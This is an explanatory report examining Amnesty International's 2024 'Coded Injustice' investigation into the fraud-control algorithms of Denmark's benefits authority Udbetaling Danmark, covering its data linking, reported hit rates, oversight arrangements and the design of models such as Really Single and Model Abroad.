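# Amnesty International's "Coded Injustice" report on Denmark's welfare fraud detection algorithms

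## The report, the benefits authority and how Amnesty investigated it

Amnesty International's *Coded Injustice* (2024) investigates the algorithms that Denmark's benefits authority, Udbetaling Danmark (UDK, roughly "Payments Denmark"), uses to select benefit recipients for fraud checks. The report, published on 13 November 2024, makes three main charges. Amnesty argues that UDK keeps recipients and their households under mass surveillance by linking their records across public databases. It also argues that the models that search those records risk discriminating against migrants, people on low incomes, disabled people and others whose lives differ from a Danish norm, and that the system may amount to social scoring, which the European Union's AI Act bans. Two weeks later, UDK's board rejected the criticism in a statement to the employment minister, accusing Amnesty of knowingly basing large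 parts of its case on factual errors (Udbetaling Danmark, 2024).

Similar algorithms have a bad record elsewhere in Europe. In 2021 Amnesty International found that the Dutch system for detecting childcare benefit fraud treated foreign nationality as a risk factor. Many families fell into debt and some lost their homes. In 2023 Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, found that a model in Rotterdam discriminated by ethnicity, age, gender and parenthood. Amnesty never obtained the material it needed for a statistical test in Denmark, and much of the argument over *Coded Injustice* concerns the lack of one.

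### Who runs the system

The Danish parliament created Udbetaling Danmark (UDK) in 2012 and, over the next three years, moved several benefits to it from the municipalities. The government expected this to cut administrative costs by 35%. UDK now pays out child benefits, state pensions, housing benefits, and maternity and paternity benefits, among others. In 2021 it paid about DKK 241 billion (EUR 32 billion) to some 2.4 million people, roughly half of the country's adults according to Amnesty International. By late 2024, UDK put the yearly sum at DKK 260 billion.

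UDK has a board but no employees. Its staff and IT come from Arbejdsmarkedets Tillægspension (ATP), the supplementary pension scheme to which Danish wage earners belong by law. ATP got this work without a tender, under a 2012 agreement that fell outside the usual procurement rules. Officials told Amnesty International that the government trusted ATP and that ATP already had the necessary apparatus. In 2015, after a deal between the government and KL, the association of Danish municipalities, UDK gained a Joint Data Unit. The unit links personal records from several public databases, which is known as register merging, and develops the fraud-control models that search them.

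Amnesty calls ATP a private company in some places and, correctly, a self-governing institution in others. Section 1 of the Danish Ministry of Employment's *Consolidated Act on the Danish Labour Market Supplementary Pension Scheme* (2024) establishes ATP and allows it to administer tasks that other laws assign to it. The Max Planck Institute for Social Law and Social Policy's *Danish Labour Market Supplementary Pension* lists ATP as a self-governing institution dating from a 1964 law. UDK is also a self-governing institution, with public authority under the Ministry of Employment, according to a minister's June 2023 answer to parliament, filed in the Folketinget's *DIU Alm.del* (2023).

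Whether ATP is classed as a company or an arm of the state matters for one of the lesser criticisms. Amnesty International criticises ATP for failing to look for and address the harm its operations may cause, as the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights expect of companies. UDK and ATP gave no detailed answer to Amnesty's questions about this. If ATP is better seen as an arm of the state, Denmark's own human rights obligations cover the same conduct, so the criticism still applies on a different basis.

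NNIT, a commercial IT supplier, develops models for maternity benefits to ATP's specifications. ATP controls the models and can change them. ATP told Amnesty International that it sets no data protection or human rights requirements for NNIT, because NNIT "does not carry out data-driven control" of UDK's benefits. Amnesty finds this hard to reconcile with NNIT's role in developing the models. Both statements may be true, because a supplier can build a model without running it, but it can still introduce bias while building it. NNIT declined to describe its contract, citing confidentiality.

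Amnesty concludes that UDK and ATP lack adequate independent oversight. UDK's board is responsible for ATP's performance, yet officials told Amnesty that ATP writes the data protection and ethics guidelines and that the board "can't really do much about that". According to a Folketinget document, the annual review by the Ministry of Employment, which oversees the board, covers whether the board runs UDK lawfully but does not cover daily operations. The Danish Data Protection Authority told Amnesty that it acts on inquiries and complaints. The ministry's labour market agency, STAR, disagrees with Amnesty's conclusion, saying that the board accounts for data protection compliance every year and that parliament can ask for information at any time. UDK also cites internal and external auditors and the national appeals board. Neither STAR nor UDK named a body with the specific job of testing how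 the models treat different groups of people.

### Where the models enter

Danish authorities check benefits in three control steps, according to the outline that Aarhus Municipality gave Amnesty International. In step 1, a caseworker assesses whether an applicant is entitled to the benefit. Step 2 covers the follow-up checks that the law requires in selected cases while payments are running. Step 3 begins when something about a case raises a question (an *undring*, or "wonder", in Danish), and a specialised control team at UDK or in the municipality examines the case more closely.

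The fraud-control models are used at step 3, and everyone they assess has already passed the entitlement check and begun to receive money. The models estimate how likely it is that a current payment involves fraud or error, rather than simply repeating the check against the rules. The highest-ranked cases go on a "wonder list" (*undringsliste*). UDK's own investigators work through this list, and the Joint Data Unit shares municipal cases with the municipalities responsible for them. Municipal investigators learn which cases the models have picked, but not how the models work. Other cases reach step 3 without a model, through a neighbour's tip-off or a referral from the police, social services or another authority.

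A caseworker then reviews each flagged case, as UDK emphasised in its reply to Amnesty International. A minister told the Folketinget in April 2023 that an authority cannot legally stop a benefit based on register merging alone. It has to examine the case, hear the recipient and explain how to appeal. Amnesty accepts that people make the decisions. It objects to the selection, which opens an inquiry into someone's home and household, and that person may not know that an algorithm was involved. Copenhagen Municipality writes to people that it has selected them through a "registry comparison" and will check whether they live at their registered address. The letter does not mention an algorithm, and the Public Administration Act does not require it to. An official in the city's control unit said that recipients often call to ask what the wording means.

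### What Amnesty did

Others had studied UDK before Amnesty's report. Justitia, a Danish legal think tank, published an analysis of UDK's "systematic monitoring" in 2019, and the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch followed in 2020. *Når algoritmer sagsbehandler* ("When algorithms handle cases"), by Denmark's national human rights institution, the Institut for Menneskerettigheder, examined public authorities' use of algorithms. In March 2023, Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED used documents they had obtained to report that UDK's models used variables such as nationality. In *Spørgsmål 45* (2023), the Folketing, Denmark's parliament, asked a minister to comment on that passage of their reporting. The legal article *Udbetaling Danmark som digital forvaltning* (September 2024) criticised the very limited access to the criteria behind the child benefit checks.

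Amnesty's research ran from May 2022 to April 2024. It began with desk research, which included documents shared by Lighthouse Reports, and nine preliminary meetings with academics, journalists and civil society leaders. Between September 2023 and January 2024, Amnesty conducted 34 interviews with officials, politicians, academics, journalists and people affected by the system. Two of these were with UDK and ATP staff, including data scientists. Twelve disabled people, all but one of them over 50, took part in two focus groups that Amnesty arranged with the Dansk Handicap Foundation. Amnesty individually interviewed six women with refugee backgrounds, from Iraq, Syria and Lebanon, whom it found through Mino Danmark, an organisation that works with marginalised communities.

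Caseworkers in 25 women's shelters also answered a survey, which the shelters' national organisation, LOKK, ran in October 2023. Seven of them (28%) said that women in their shelters lacked the technology to apply for benefits. Amnesty International cites this result to argue that UDK's reliance on online applications also shuts vulnerable people out. STAR responds that people who cannot cope with the digital system can get help or an exemption. The survey result is not evidence about how the models choose cases.

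Amnesty heard from 18 benefit recipients, recruited through organisations that work with them. They could describe what constant checking feels like and which living arrangements attract suspicion, but not how common either is. Amnesty also struggled to find people willing to talk about being investigated by UDK, which it attributes to fear of the authorities. People under investigation may not know whether a model or a neighbour's report triggered it. The testimony is therefore evidence about the whole fraud control system, including its letters, interviews and home visits, more than about the algorithms.

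### What UDK released and what it withheld

Amnesty depended on UDK for evidence about the models themselves. It sent nine freedom of information requests to seven bodies: UDK/ATP, the Ministry of Employment, the Data Protection Authority and four municipalities. It also asked UDK's data scientists to take part in a joint audit.

| What Amnesty asked UDK for | Outcome | UDK's reason |
|---|---|---|
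| A joint audit (January 2024) | Refused, 2 February 2024 | The data are sensitive, and details of the models would help fraudsters |
| Code and data | Refused | The same |
| Design documents for the models (March 2024) | Redacted documents on four models, 26 April 2024 | Full disclosure would show people how to evade the controls |
| Demographic data alongside the models' risk classifications | Refused | UDK does not hold the demographic data and overwrites its record of high-risk cases |
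| Records of UDK's own tests and evaluations | Refused | UDK does not keep them |

The four models Amnesty International saw may be a small part of the system or most of it. Amnesty compares them with a figure of up to 60 algorithms, which dates from 2019 and covers fraud detection "and other purposes". In a later count, given in a questionnaire, UDK listed only six control solutions that used artificial intelligence, according to Folketingets Ombudsmand's *Myndigheder kan ikke generelt undlade at ekstrahere forkerte oplysninger* (2025), the parliamentary ombudsman's ruling on someone else's request for access. The two figures probably count different things, so "four out of 60" is an unreliable measure of how much of the system Amnesty saw.

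The redactions hindered Amnesty more than the number of models did. UDK had blacked out many of the inputs (the data a model takes in) and the weights, which determine how much each input counts. A partial exception is a model called Really Single. *How We Did It*, an article by Amnesty's team for the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN), reproduces a chart of how strongly each input influences that model.

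Udbetaling Danmark says it gave Amnesty considerable insight into its data-driven checks but limited insight into the central algorithms, and that it was as open as it could be without showing people how to evade the checks. A parliamentary committee received fuller information in confidence when the employment ministry answered its question about the registers and algorithms in August 2023 (Beskæftigelsesministeriet, 2023).

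The worry about evasion is reasonable for weights and thresholds. For totals, UDK gave a different reason, saying it had no such data. Evasion would be a poor reason to withhold them, since a fraudster gains very little from knowing how many foreign citizens a model flagged last year. Amnesty International concedes that deleting or never collecting sensitive data protects people's privacy, but says it asked only for aggregate figures.

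Without those figures nobody can run a statistical test for bias, which compares a model's results across groups. The simplest test compares flag rates, meaning the share of screened people in each group whom the model flags. Comparing false positive rates is more informative. A group's false positive rate is the share of its members with correct payments whom the model flags anyway. To calculate either rate, an analyst has to know which group people belong to and whom the model flagged. The false positive rate also requires knowing which payments were in order. Amnesty had none of this data. With the code, it could instead have fed the model invented recipients who differed only in citizenship and checked whether the result changed. The design documents can show that a model uses citizenship, but not how many more foreigners it flags as a result.

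UDK says it checks for fairness. In January 2024 its officials told Amnesty International that they aim for roughly the same true positive rate, the share of real fraud and error cases that a model catches, in different demographic groups. Amnesty objects that this measure ignores people who are wrongly suspected. A made-up example shows why this matters. Two groups of 1,000 recipients each contain ten real cases, and a model catches eight in each group, for a true positive rate of 80%. If the model also flags 20 honest people in the first group and 100 in the second, the second group faces five times as many groundless inquiries, but the true positive rate is still 80% in both.

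It is also unclear how UDK could compare demographic groups without demographic data. It may have used something like citizenship, which it takes from the population register, but outsiders cannot check this without a record of the tests. Amnesty could not measure whether the models flag migrants or disabled people more often than their cases warrant, and UDK has produced no figures that would settle the question.

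Amnesty sent its findings to UDK and ATP on 17 October 2024, to the Ministry of Employment on 18 October and to NNIT on 23 October. UDK replied on 30 October and 1 November, and the ministry and NNIT replied on 1 November.

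## The data gathered on benefit recipients and the charge of mass surveillance

The charge of mass surveillance depends less than Amnesty's other two charges on the material that UDK withheld. Danish law sets out which records UDK may collect, and the authorities have confirmed much of how they use them. The dispute is mainly about whether UDK needs so much information on so many people to find a fairly small number of wrong payments.

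### Which records UDK links

Amnesty International lists ten public data sources that the Joint Data Unit merges for fraud control.

| Source | Contents |
|---|---|
| Civil registration system (CPR) | Addresses and moves, citizenship, place of birth, marital status, family and household members |
| Buildings and dwellings register (BBR) | Building and housing conditions |
| Business register (CVR) | Company ownership and business ties |
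| Income data | Income |
| R75 | Tax information |
| VAT data | Value added tax |
| Regional data | Health data |
| STAR data | Cash benefits and sickness benefits |
| SU data | Student grants |
| Motor vehicle register | Car ownership and use |

A separate unit, the Joint Data Unit Abroad, asks foreign authorities about people who claim or receive Danish benefits. It collects information on where they live, when they enter and leave a country, their marital status and children, and any property, vehicles or benefits they have abroad.

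The Act on Udbetaling Danmark allows UDK, and therefore ATP, to fetch and link records without asking the people concerned. It also requires UDK and the municipalities to exchange information about a recipient's spouse, partner or "presumed cohabitant", and about other actual or presumed members of the household. Some of these people may not receive benefits themselves. UDK indirectly confirmed that it uses data about other people when it told Folketingets Ombudsmand that releasing certain details would disclose which facts about them it uses to check whether a recipient is single.

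Amnesty International stresses that nobody consents to this. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), however, a public authority can rely on a statute instead of consent to use personal data. Amnesty's better point is that recipients have no real choice, because they must give up privacy to receive money they are entitled to. This makes the limits in the law more important.

The two sides also disagree about how sensitive the data are. STAR says that UDK may cross-reference only non-sensitive personal data, yet Amnesty's list includes health data from the regions. Amnesty adds that ordinary records can act as proxies for sensitive facts. A person's place of birth may suggest their ethnicity, and their spouse's details may disclose their sexual orientation. STAR's reply does not address what someone could infer from the records.

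UDK processes the linked data on a cloud platform called SPARK and reruns the models every month. The resulting wonder list goes to investigators at UDK and in the municipalities. Some municipalities can also look up cases in the Joint Data Unit's database. Municipal investigators then gather more information. Copenhagen's control unit uses income and tax records, a portal with information on foreigners, and systems that hold data on children in schools and childcare. According to Amnesty, the Legal Security Act also allows municipalities to obtain medical records, as well as financial information from employers and banks.

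UDK processes the records of millions of people before anyone has a reason to suspect them, which is what Amnesty means by "mass" surveillance. Amnesty also says the merged registers give UDK a "360-degree profile" of each recipient. That claim is broader than the evidence supports, because each model uses its own selection of data and Amnesty does not show that officials read a complete profile of everyone on benefits.

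### Social media, tips and reassessments

Once a case is open, investigators may also look at social media. UDK told Amnesty International that staff can visit public profiles when they handle an individual case, "and only there". An official in Aalborg's control unit said that staff use Facebook and Instagram to find out whether a child's parents live together, and take screenshots to use in interviews. According to Amnesty, the Danish broadcaster DR reported in 2019 that all but three of 93 municipal control teams used social media.

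DR's report featured Annette Hansen, whom Vejen Municipality accused of claiming benefits for single people while living with her boyfriend. The municipality relied on her Facebook posts and told her to repay DKK 12,500 (EUR 1,650). The National Appeals Board overturned the decision because it did not find that the couple were in a marriage-like relationship. Amnesty does not say an algorithm selected her. Her case is evidence that investigators can misread posts and that an appeal can correct the mistake.

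A representative of the Dansk Handicap Foundation and an official of SoS Racisme, an anti-racism group, told Amnesty that people were afraid to post photographs of themselves or their friends. Amnesty argues that this restricts freedom of expression as well as privacy. The accounts are plausible but mostly second-hand, and they concern municipalities more than UDK.

The claim about location data is much weaker, because Amnesty has not shown that UDK uses such data. Amnesty writes that in April 2024 the newspaper *Politiken* reported, based on documents obtained under freedom of information law, that UDK used geolocation data to check recipients' whereabouts. The article's headline, as Amnesty cites it, names the tax authorities rather than UDK. UDK told Amnesty that it does not use such data, and Amnesty has asked it to clarify. If UDK did use it, it would have a serious legal problem, because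 according to Amnesty the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that states may obtain such data only to combat serious crime or prevent serious threats to public security.

Neighbours also supply information. Anyone can report a suspected cheat anonymously through the government website borger.dk, by letter or by telephone. One participant in Amnesty's focus groups called the questioning that follows "sheet looking", because investigators ask whether one or two people are sleeping in the bed.

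Disabled people described repeated assessments of whether they still qualified for support. Zahra (not her real name), a refugee from Iraq who was injured in an explosion, had undergone 13 operations. Her municipality still put her through four years of work trials before granting her an early retirement pension. A disability representative recalled a caseworker describing a double leg amputation as temporary. A social worker said her municipality calls the parents of disabled children every year to ask, for instance, whether they still buy the same number of shoes. Representatives of disabled people told Amnesty that such questioning causes anxiety and depression.

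Amnesty says that caseworkers could rely on medical records instead. That is convincing for an amputation but less so for early retirement, which depends on both the diagnosis and the person's ability to work. In any case, municipalities carry out these assessments to decide who is entitled to support, and they could do so without UDK's models. Amnesty's report also covers private insurers that hire detectives to watch claimants. This testimony describes how intrusive life on benefits can be, but it adds little to the case against register merging.

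### The legal test and the 2023 results

Human rights law allows a state to interfere with privacy under certain conditions. According to Amnesty International, the interference must have a basis in law and serve a legitimate aim. It must also be necessary, meaning that the state uses the least intrusive method available, and proportionate, meaning that the harm does not outweigh the benefit. There must be safeguards against abuse, including transparency.

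UDK answers that its data use is "legally grounded" and that its checks are proportionate and have a clear purpose. The statute does give UDK a legal basis, and Amnesty does not seriously dispute that preventing wrong payments is a legitimate aim. It mainly disputes whether the data use and checks are necessary and proportionate. Amnesty argues that an ineffective tool cannot be necessary, so it matters how often the checks find anything.

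UDK initially gave Amnesty no totals, but when Amnesty asked again shortly before publication, UDK supplied results for three groups of checks in 2023. The percentages below are calculated from those figures.

| Check | Cases requested | Cases opened | Benefit stopped or reduced | As share of requested cases | As share of opened cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single status | 412 | 292 | 135 | 33% | 46% |
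| Unreported departure from Denmark | 511 | 351 | 36 | 7% | 10% |
| Parental leave | 491 | 207 | 72 | 15% | 35% |

"Requested" cases are those UDK's control team chose to receive, and "opened" cases are those it thought worth investigating. Staff set aside 564 of the 1,414 requested cases, about 40%, without opening an investigation. This supports UDK's claim that caseworkers do more than approve the algorithm's choices.

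UDK judges the quality of its checks by the share of cases that staff open. The departure check does well on that measure, at 69%, even though only 7% of the requested cases led to a change in benefits. Amnesty is right to object to this measure, because a model could score highly by producing cases that look suspicious to staff but usually turn out to be in order.

UDK warned that a case opened in one year may close in another, so some of the benefits stopped or reduced in 2023 came from cases opened earlier. Amnesty still concludes that 54% of opened single-status cases, almost 90% of departure cases and 65% of parental leave cases led to no further action. Some of these cases may still have been open. If UDK opens about the same number of cases every year, the percentages should be roughly right, but if the number is growing, they will be too high. This may affect the departure figure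 most, since investigators may have to wait for replies from abroad.

The figures also combine fraud with honest mistakes, and the parental leave row covers more than one check. Amnesty once writes that many cases are "false negatives" and therefore wrongly investigated, but it means false positives. A false negative is a wrong payment that the model misses, and UDK gave no figures for those.

UDK's control team told Amnesty that it handles 5,000 to 6,000 cases a year, and that about 1,800 of them, roughly 30%, come from the algorithms. An official said he would like more cases from the algorithms, but the law obliges the team to take every case that neighbours and other authorities send in. Amnesty considers it disproportionate to process the data of millions of people when UDK can inspect only a few thousand cases a year, many of which turn out to be in order.

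### How the hit rates compare

A hit rate of 7% or 33% is hard to judge without something to compare it with. If UDK checked pensioners at random and found that 1% had left Denmark without reporting it, a model with a 7% hit rate would be seven times better than chance. If 30% of tips from neighbours led to a result, the same model would look poor. Amnesty had no hit rates for tips or random checks. UDK would also have to investigate a random sample of unflagged people to estimate how many wrong payments the models miss.

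Part of the comparison uses newer municipal figures from *Effektmåling af kommunernes kontrolindsats 2025*, which KL, the association of municipalities, published in 2026. The figures cover in-depth checks by 93 control units serving 98% of the population. The last column below divides repayment claims and expected future savings by the number of cases.

| Source of case | Cases | Cases with a financial result | Hit rate | Average value per case |
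|---|---|---|---|---|
| The municipality itself | 9,427 | 3,775 | 40% | DKK 40,700 |
| Joint Data Unit | 6,443 | 1,590 | 25% | DKK 12,100 |
| Anonymous tips | 1,899 | 478 | 25% | DKK 21,800 |
| UDK | 492 | 158 | 32% | DKK 10,900 |
| Police | 283 | 87 | 31% | DKK 37,100 |
| Named tips | 283 | 51 | 18% | DKK 14,700 |

Cases from the Joint Data Unit succeed as often as anonymous tips but bring in only about half as much money each. Cases that municipalities start themselves succeed more often and bring in more money each, perhaps because staff know the families and businesses involved. KL also reports a 16% hit rate for airport checks and 39% for referrals from the tax authority. The results in those two rows are identical down to the last krone figure, so at least one is probably a copying error.

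These figures are not enough to determine whether the four models Amnesty examined are effective. They cover benefits that municipalities control, such as social assistance, childcare subsidies and sickness benefits, and most of the Joint Data Unit's cases come from register merging in general. Different sources may also produce different kinds of cases, and there is still no random check to compare them with. KL also has an interest in the results, because it works with the Joint Data Unit to develop municipal control. It credits the unit's tools with helping to catch people such as those who start companies while on sick leave.

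An official in Copenhagen's control unit told Amnesty International that "more often than not there is no fraud" in the cases UDK sends, and that the people who built the models had not worked with cases. KL's figures also show no fraud in most of UDK's cases, but the same is true of cases from every major source, including those based on the municipalities' own suspicions.

Copenhagen also gave Amnesty a breakdown by source of its cases about people's place of residence. Register searches produced 22 cases in 2022 and 80 in 2023, compared with 9 and 11 from citizens and 327 and 329 from public authorities. Amnesty uses these numbers to question whether such extensive surveillance is worthwhile. Register searches produced far fewer cases than public authorities did, but more than citizens did, and their share rose from 6% to 19% in a year. The numbers also don't include how many cases from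 each source led to a result.

Some uses of linked data are less intrusive than others. KL's *Effektmåling af kommunernes kontrolindsats 2022* counts cases that arise from register-based control as in-depth control cases. According to KL's *Effektmåling af kommunernes kontrolindsats 2024*, information about a recipient's new circumstances now goes straight into the municipal benefits system in some of these cases, and the usual caseworker can correct the payment there without opening a control case. The municipality still relies on linked data, but it can prevent a mistake without treating the recipient as a suspect.

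Register merging finds enough wrong payments that it is hard to call useless. But the state has to justify an intrusion on privacy, and UDK has not shown that less data or a gentler method would fail. Amnesty does not name an alternative that would find the same cases. The justification may differ from check to check. A 33% hit rate is a much better argument for using household data than 7% is for using data on travel, property and bank accounts. Even the departure check might be worthwhile if it stops large pensions that would otherwise be paid for years, but UDK gave Amnesty no amounts.

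### Oversight, notice and appeal

Strong safeguards could make such extensive data use easier to defend. The Ministry of Employment supervises UDK's board but told Amnesty International that it cannot instruct UDK on handling cases or training staff. Amnesty's description of this supervision as being about efficiency and better fraud control is incomplete, because Beskæftigelsesministeriet's *Tilsynsskema vedrørende 2023 til Udbetaling Danmarks bestyrelse* (2024) also lists citizens' legal certainty among its four main areas.

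The ministry's indicators for legal certainty include processing times and complaints. UDK received 11,447 complaints in 2023 and, on reconsideration, found in the citizen's favour in 5% of complaint cases. Auditors judged ATP's data security satisfactory, although an audit statement on one supplier's systems had a reservation about logging and monitoring. A model could flag far too many innocent people without affecting any of these results.

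The Danish Data Protection Authority told Amnesty that UDK, as the body in charge of the data, is responsible for safeguards and for deciding whether to carry out impact assessments. Amnesty criticises the authority's lack of power to investigate on its own initiative, but also urges the authority to use its existing powers to order UDK to hand over information. According to Folketingets Ombudsmand, the authority had already sent UDK a questionnaire in 2023 as part of a survey of artificial intelligence in the public sector.

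Amnesty also asked UDK, the ministry and four municipalities for the findings of any data protection impact assessments, which examine the risks that data processing poses to people's rights. None provided any. UDK did have an assessment, dated 20 June 2023, with six annexes. A journalist requested it in April 2024 and received parts in May. UDK told the ombudsman that it had not given the assessment to the Data Protection Authority or anyone else outside UDK.

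The ombudsman ruled in February 2025 that UDK had made significant errors in handling the journalist's request. Before releasing the assessment, UDK had added the word "can" to several headings because it considered the originals wrong. It had also withheld facts that it now believed to be incorrect, saying that the employee who wrote the assessment had been misinformed. The ombudsman objected that the public should be able to check those facts because UDK had used them to assess the risks to people's rights. UDK reopened the case and released the withheld facts in March 2025. The ombudsman accepted UDK's refusal to disclose details that would help people evade the checks.

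Caseworkers are the main safeguard in individual cases. Aarhus, Aalborg, Ishøj and Copenhagen told Amnesty International that their caseworkers receive no training on bias or discrimination, though the municipalities say they follow data protection and administrative law. ATP said its staff complete GDPR training but did not say whether they learn about bias. Amnesty wants caseworkers to be trained to recognise automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's suggestion too readily.

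People under investigation can defend themselves. Copenhagen's letter invites the recipient to send a lease, proof of rent payments or a bank statement. The recipient may also get an interview and can appeal the decision. Under section 19 of the Public Administration Act, an authority must tell people about facts that count against them and let them respond before it decides.

Recipients can therefore prove where they live without knowing that an algorithm selected them. They are then unlikely to ask why, or to complain that it picks people like them too often. This also weakens oversight by the Data Protection Authority, which relies heavily on complaints. Amnesty wants UDK and the municipalities to tell people when an algorithm has flagged them, and wants parliament to add rules on automated decision-making to the Public Administration Act.

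## How the models choose people and whether they discriminate

Amnesty International bases its claim of discrimination mainly on the design of four models. UDK's redacted documents disclose some of the models' inputs but nothing about the people the models select. Amnesty can therefore show that a design is likely to affect some groups more than others, but it has not measured whether this happens.

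UDK once planned to be more open about its criteria. In March 2015, a minister told parliament that the agency intended to publish the criteria for its wonder lists on the government website borger.dk. The table below lists what Amnesty could learn about the newer models.

| Model | What it checks | Method | Known inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really Single | Ordinary child allowance for single parents and pension supplement for single pensioners | Isolation forest | Income, marital status, past cohabitation, time in the area and country, home size and rooms, time since a new child's father was single, "regional contact" |
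| Model Abroad | Undeclared departure from Denmark | Naïve Bayes and random forest | Entry and exit, citizenship, unknown spouse, income, property, bank account, "advance information" |
| Fictitious Employment | Maternity benefits | Naïve Bayes | Salary, pay rises before leave, salary registrations, contract length, failure to return to work, departure from Denmark, employer's right to a refund, family ties to the employer |
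| Unusual Sickness Absence | Sickness benefits | DBSCAN clustering | Too heavily redacted to list |

Under the EU's Race Equality Directive, direct discrimination means treating someone worse than others in a comparable situation because of their racial or ethnic origin. Indirect discrimination means applying a neutral rule that puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage, unless the authority using the rule can show that it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. Direct discrimination can almost never be justified in this way.

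Udbetaling Danmark says that the Joint Data Unit has no legal authority to use data on ethnicity or religion, and does not use any. A model without this data can still disadvantage an ethnic group if it uses a proxy for ethnicity, such as postcode in a segregated city.

Amnesty International also argues that the models reflect structural discrimination in Danish law and politics. It cites, for example, a rule that grants full child benefits only if a parent has lived or worked in Denmark for six of the past ten years. In 2023 the European Committee of Social Rights found the required period excessive. STAR replies that the government judged the rule compatible with Denmark's international obligations, and that recipients can still get basic support. The rule disadvantages newly arrived refugees, but parliament wrote it into law, and it would have the same effect if UDK had no models.

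### Really Single

Denmark pays single parents and single pensioners extra because they have no partner to share costs and chores. Long before Amnesty's investigation, UDK was looking for people who falsely claimed to be single. An answer to parliament from the 2014–15 session describes a search for recipients registered as single whose links to other people's addresses and families suggest they have a partner.

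Really Single uses an isolation forest, a method for finding people who differ from the rest of a group. The algorithm picks an input at random, such as the number of residents in a home, and splits the group at a random value. It keeps splitting until each person is alone, then starts again, many times over. Someone unusual tends to end up alone after a few splits, while someone typical needs many. The standard score is:

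s = 2^(−h/c)

Here h is the average number of splits it takes to isolate the person, and c is the average expected for a group of that size. A score close to 1 marks an outlier, and a score of 0.5 or less is ordinary.

In an invented example, 256 pensioners say they are single, and c is about 10.2. Most live alone in flats of 50 to 90 square metres, and a typical pensioner takes 12 splits to isolate, for a score of 0.44. One woman shares 60 square metres with five other people. Isolating her takes only four splits, so she scores 0.76. A man living alone in 250 square metres might also score highly. The algorithm measures how rare their circumstances are and has no information about whether either of them has a partner, so it works as a fraud check only if people who hide a partner also look unusual in the data.

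Amnesty International calls this model unsupervised in one place and supervised in another. A supervised model learns from past cases that someone has labelled, for example as fraud or not fraud. An isolation forest normally needs no labels, so "unsupervised" is probably right. If so, the model does not learn prejudice from earlier investigations, and any bias would come from the inputs UDK chose and from which ways of living are rare in Denmark.

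The chart of input weights suggests that housing matters a lot. UDK's officials gave Amnesty the example of "20 grown-up people registered in a flat with only two rooms". Amnesty infers that the model tends to pick people who live alone in large homes or with many others in small ones. The officials also said the buildings register contains many mistakes because owners don't always report changes. A family that added two bedrooms without reporting them could look overcrowded.

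Amnesty's best evidence that this could affect ethnic groups differently comes from Liversage and Rytter (2022), in *De nye gamle* ("The new old"). Amnesty cites them as finding that 3% of older majority Danes live in extended families, compared with 14% of older people in the Arab group, 22% of those from Turkey and 41% of those from Pakistan. Bendixen (2021), in *Elderly refugees are vulnerable and more exposed to poverty*, says the same researchers' data cover people aged 65 to 74 in 2018. Other research gives similar figures. Liversage (2019), in *Generational (dis)agreements*, found that 23% of Turkish immigrants in this age group lived in intergenerational households, and *Ældre indvandrere er oftere fattige*, from VIVE, the Danish Center for Social Science Research, puts the share of Pakistanis in extended families at over 40%.

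Differences like these can produce unequal results even if a model uses no data on ethnicity. If a model flagged 10% of people in extended families and 1% of everyone else, it would flag about 1.3% of the older majority Danes and 4.7% of the older people from Pakistan. The 10% and 1% are invented, and nobody outside UDK knows the real rates. The household figures also cover whole age groups, not just people who receive money as singles. Household differences also go beyond extended families, since Ældre Sagen's *Ældre med anden etnisk baggrund* reports that immigrants aged 65 and over live alone more often than people of Danish origin.

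The argument about extended families has a further problem, because UDK's guidelines define a cohabitant as someone the recipient could legally marry. A widow who lives with her son and his family therefore still counts as single for benefit purposes. UDK has data on family relationships and could exclude these households before running the model. It is unclear from Amnesty's documents whether it does. If it doesn't, it may be investigating people whose living arrangements are allowed under the benefit's rules.

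The boundary is much less clear for other relationships. According to the guidelines, "There are no fixed boundaries for when a person is single or cohabiting", and people can count as cohabiting without being in a relationship. Ankestyrelsen's *Praksisundersøgelse om Udbetaling Danmarks vurdering af ægteskabslignende forhold i børnetilskuds- og pensionssager*, a review by the national appeals board, sets out a stricter test. The recipient must gain practical or financial advantages from the relationship comparable to those of married or cohabiting people, which is possible even if the two live at different addresses.

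Ankestyrelsen reviewed 30 decisions that nobody had appealed and found that UDK followed the board's practice in 27. In one of the other three, UDK had relied heavily on a jointly owned summer house, although joint ownership of a property is not enough to prove a shared household. In another, money went mainly from the recipient to the supposed partner. The board warns that 30 cases are too few to generalise from. The review also does not test whom the model picks, because in several cases the recipients had themselves asked UDK to change their status. It does suggest that caseworkers have a more definite standard than the guidelines alone imply.

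Applying that standard can still be intrusive. An official at the Dane Age Association told Amnesty International about pensioners who had to explain how much time they spent with someone, whether they ate together every day and whether they did chores for each other. A former head of a citizens' service described an investigation, carried out before UDK existed, into a divorced couple who lived on different floors of the same building, shared an old car and ate with their children twice a week.

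A man in a focus group, whom Amnesty calls Charles, had been married for 46 years when his wife moved into a nursing home because of her disability. The municipality asked whether they should now count as separated, and he had to sign a letter confirming that they were still married. His case shows how offensive an official inquiry into a marriage can be, but it has little to do with Really Single, the model that looks for people who claim to be single but may have a partner. Amnesty does not show that a model selected him.

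According to UDK's own documentation, the income input helps find people who earn so little that they are unlikely to manage on their own. The reasoning is that somebody else may be supporting them. People who really do live on very little will look suspicious for the same reason. The chart suggests that income has a noticeable effect, but it doesn't show how many poor people the model flags as a result.

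UDK rejects the claim that discriminatory structures are built into its models but gave Amnesty no further explanation. In its 2023 results, a little under half of the opened single-status cases led to a change in benefits, but the results are not broken down by group. Amnesty demands that UDK ensure false positives never occur. No useful model could do this, and Amnesty acknowledges that all models make mistakes. It would be more reasonable to require UDK to show that the mistakes do not affect some groups much more than others.

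### Model Abroad

Some benefits depend on living in Denmark, and UDK uses Model Abroad to look for recipients who have left without reporting it. The model estimates how strong each person's ties to other countries are, which UDK calls foreign affiliation. It ranks these ties as weak, medium or strong relative to those of other recipients.

Amnesty International's most serious accusation is that Model Abroad directly discriminates on the basis of nationality, ethnicity and migration status. It mostly describes the other models as creating a risk of discrimination. According to the documents, UDK tested Model Abroad on old cases and agreed with its control unit to focus on people with medium or strong ties outside the EEA. Investigators would then select those with the most suspicious living conditions. Amnesty concludes that foreign affiliation is in practice treated as an indicator of fraud,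 even though UDK does not enter it as a risk factor.

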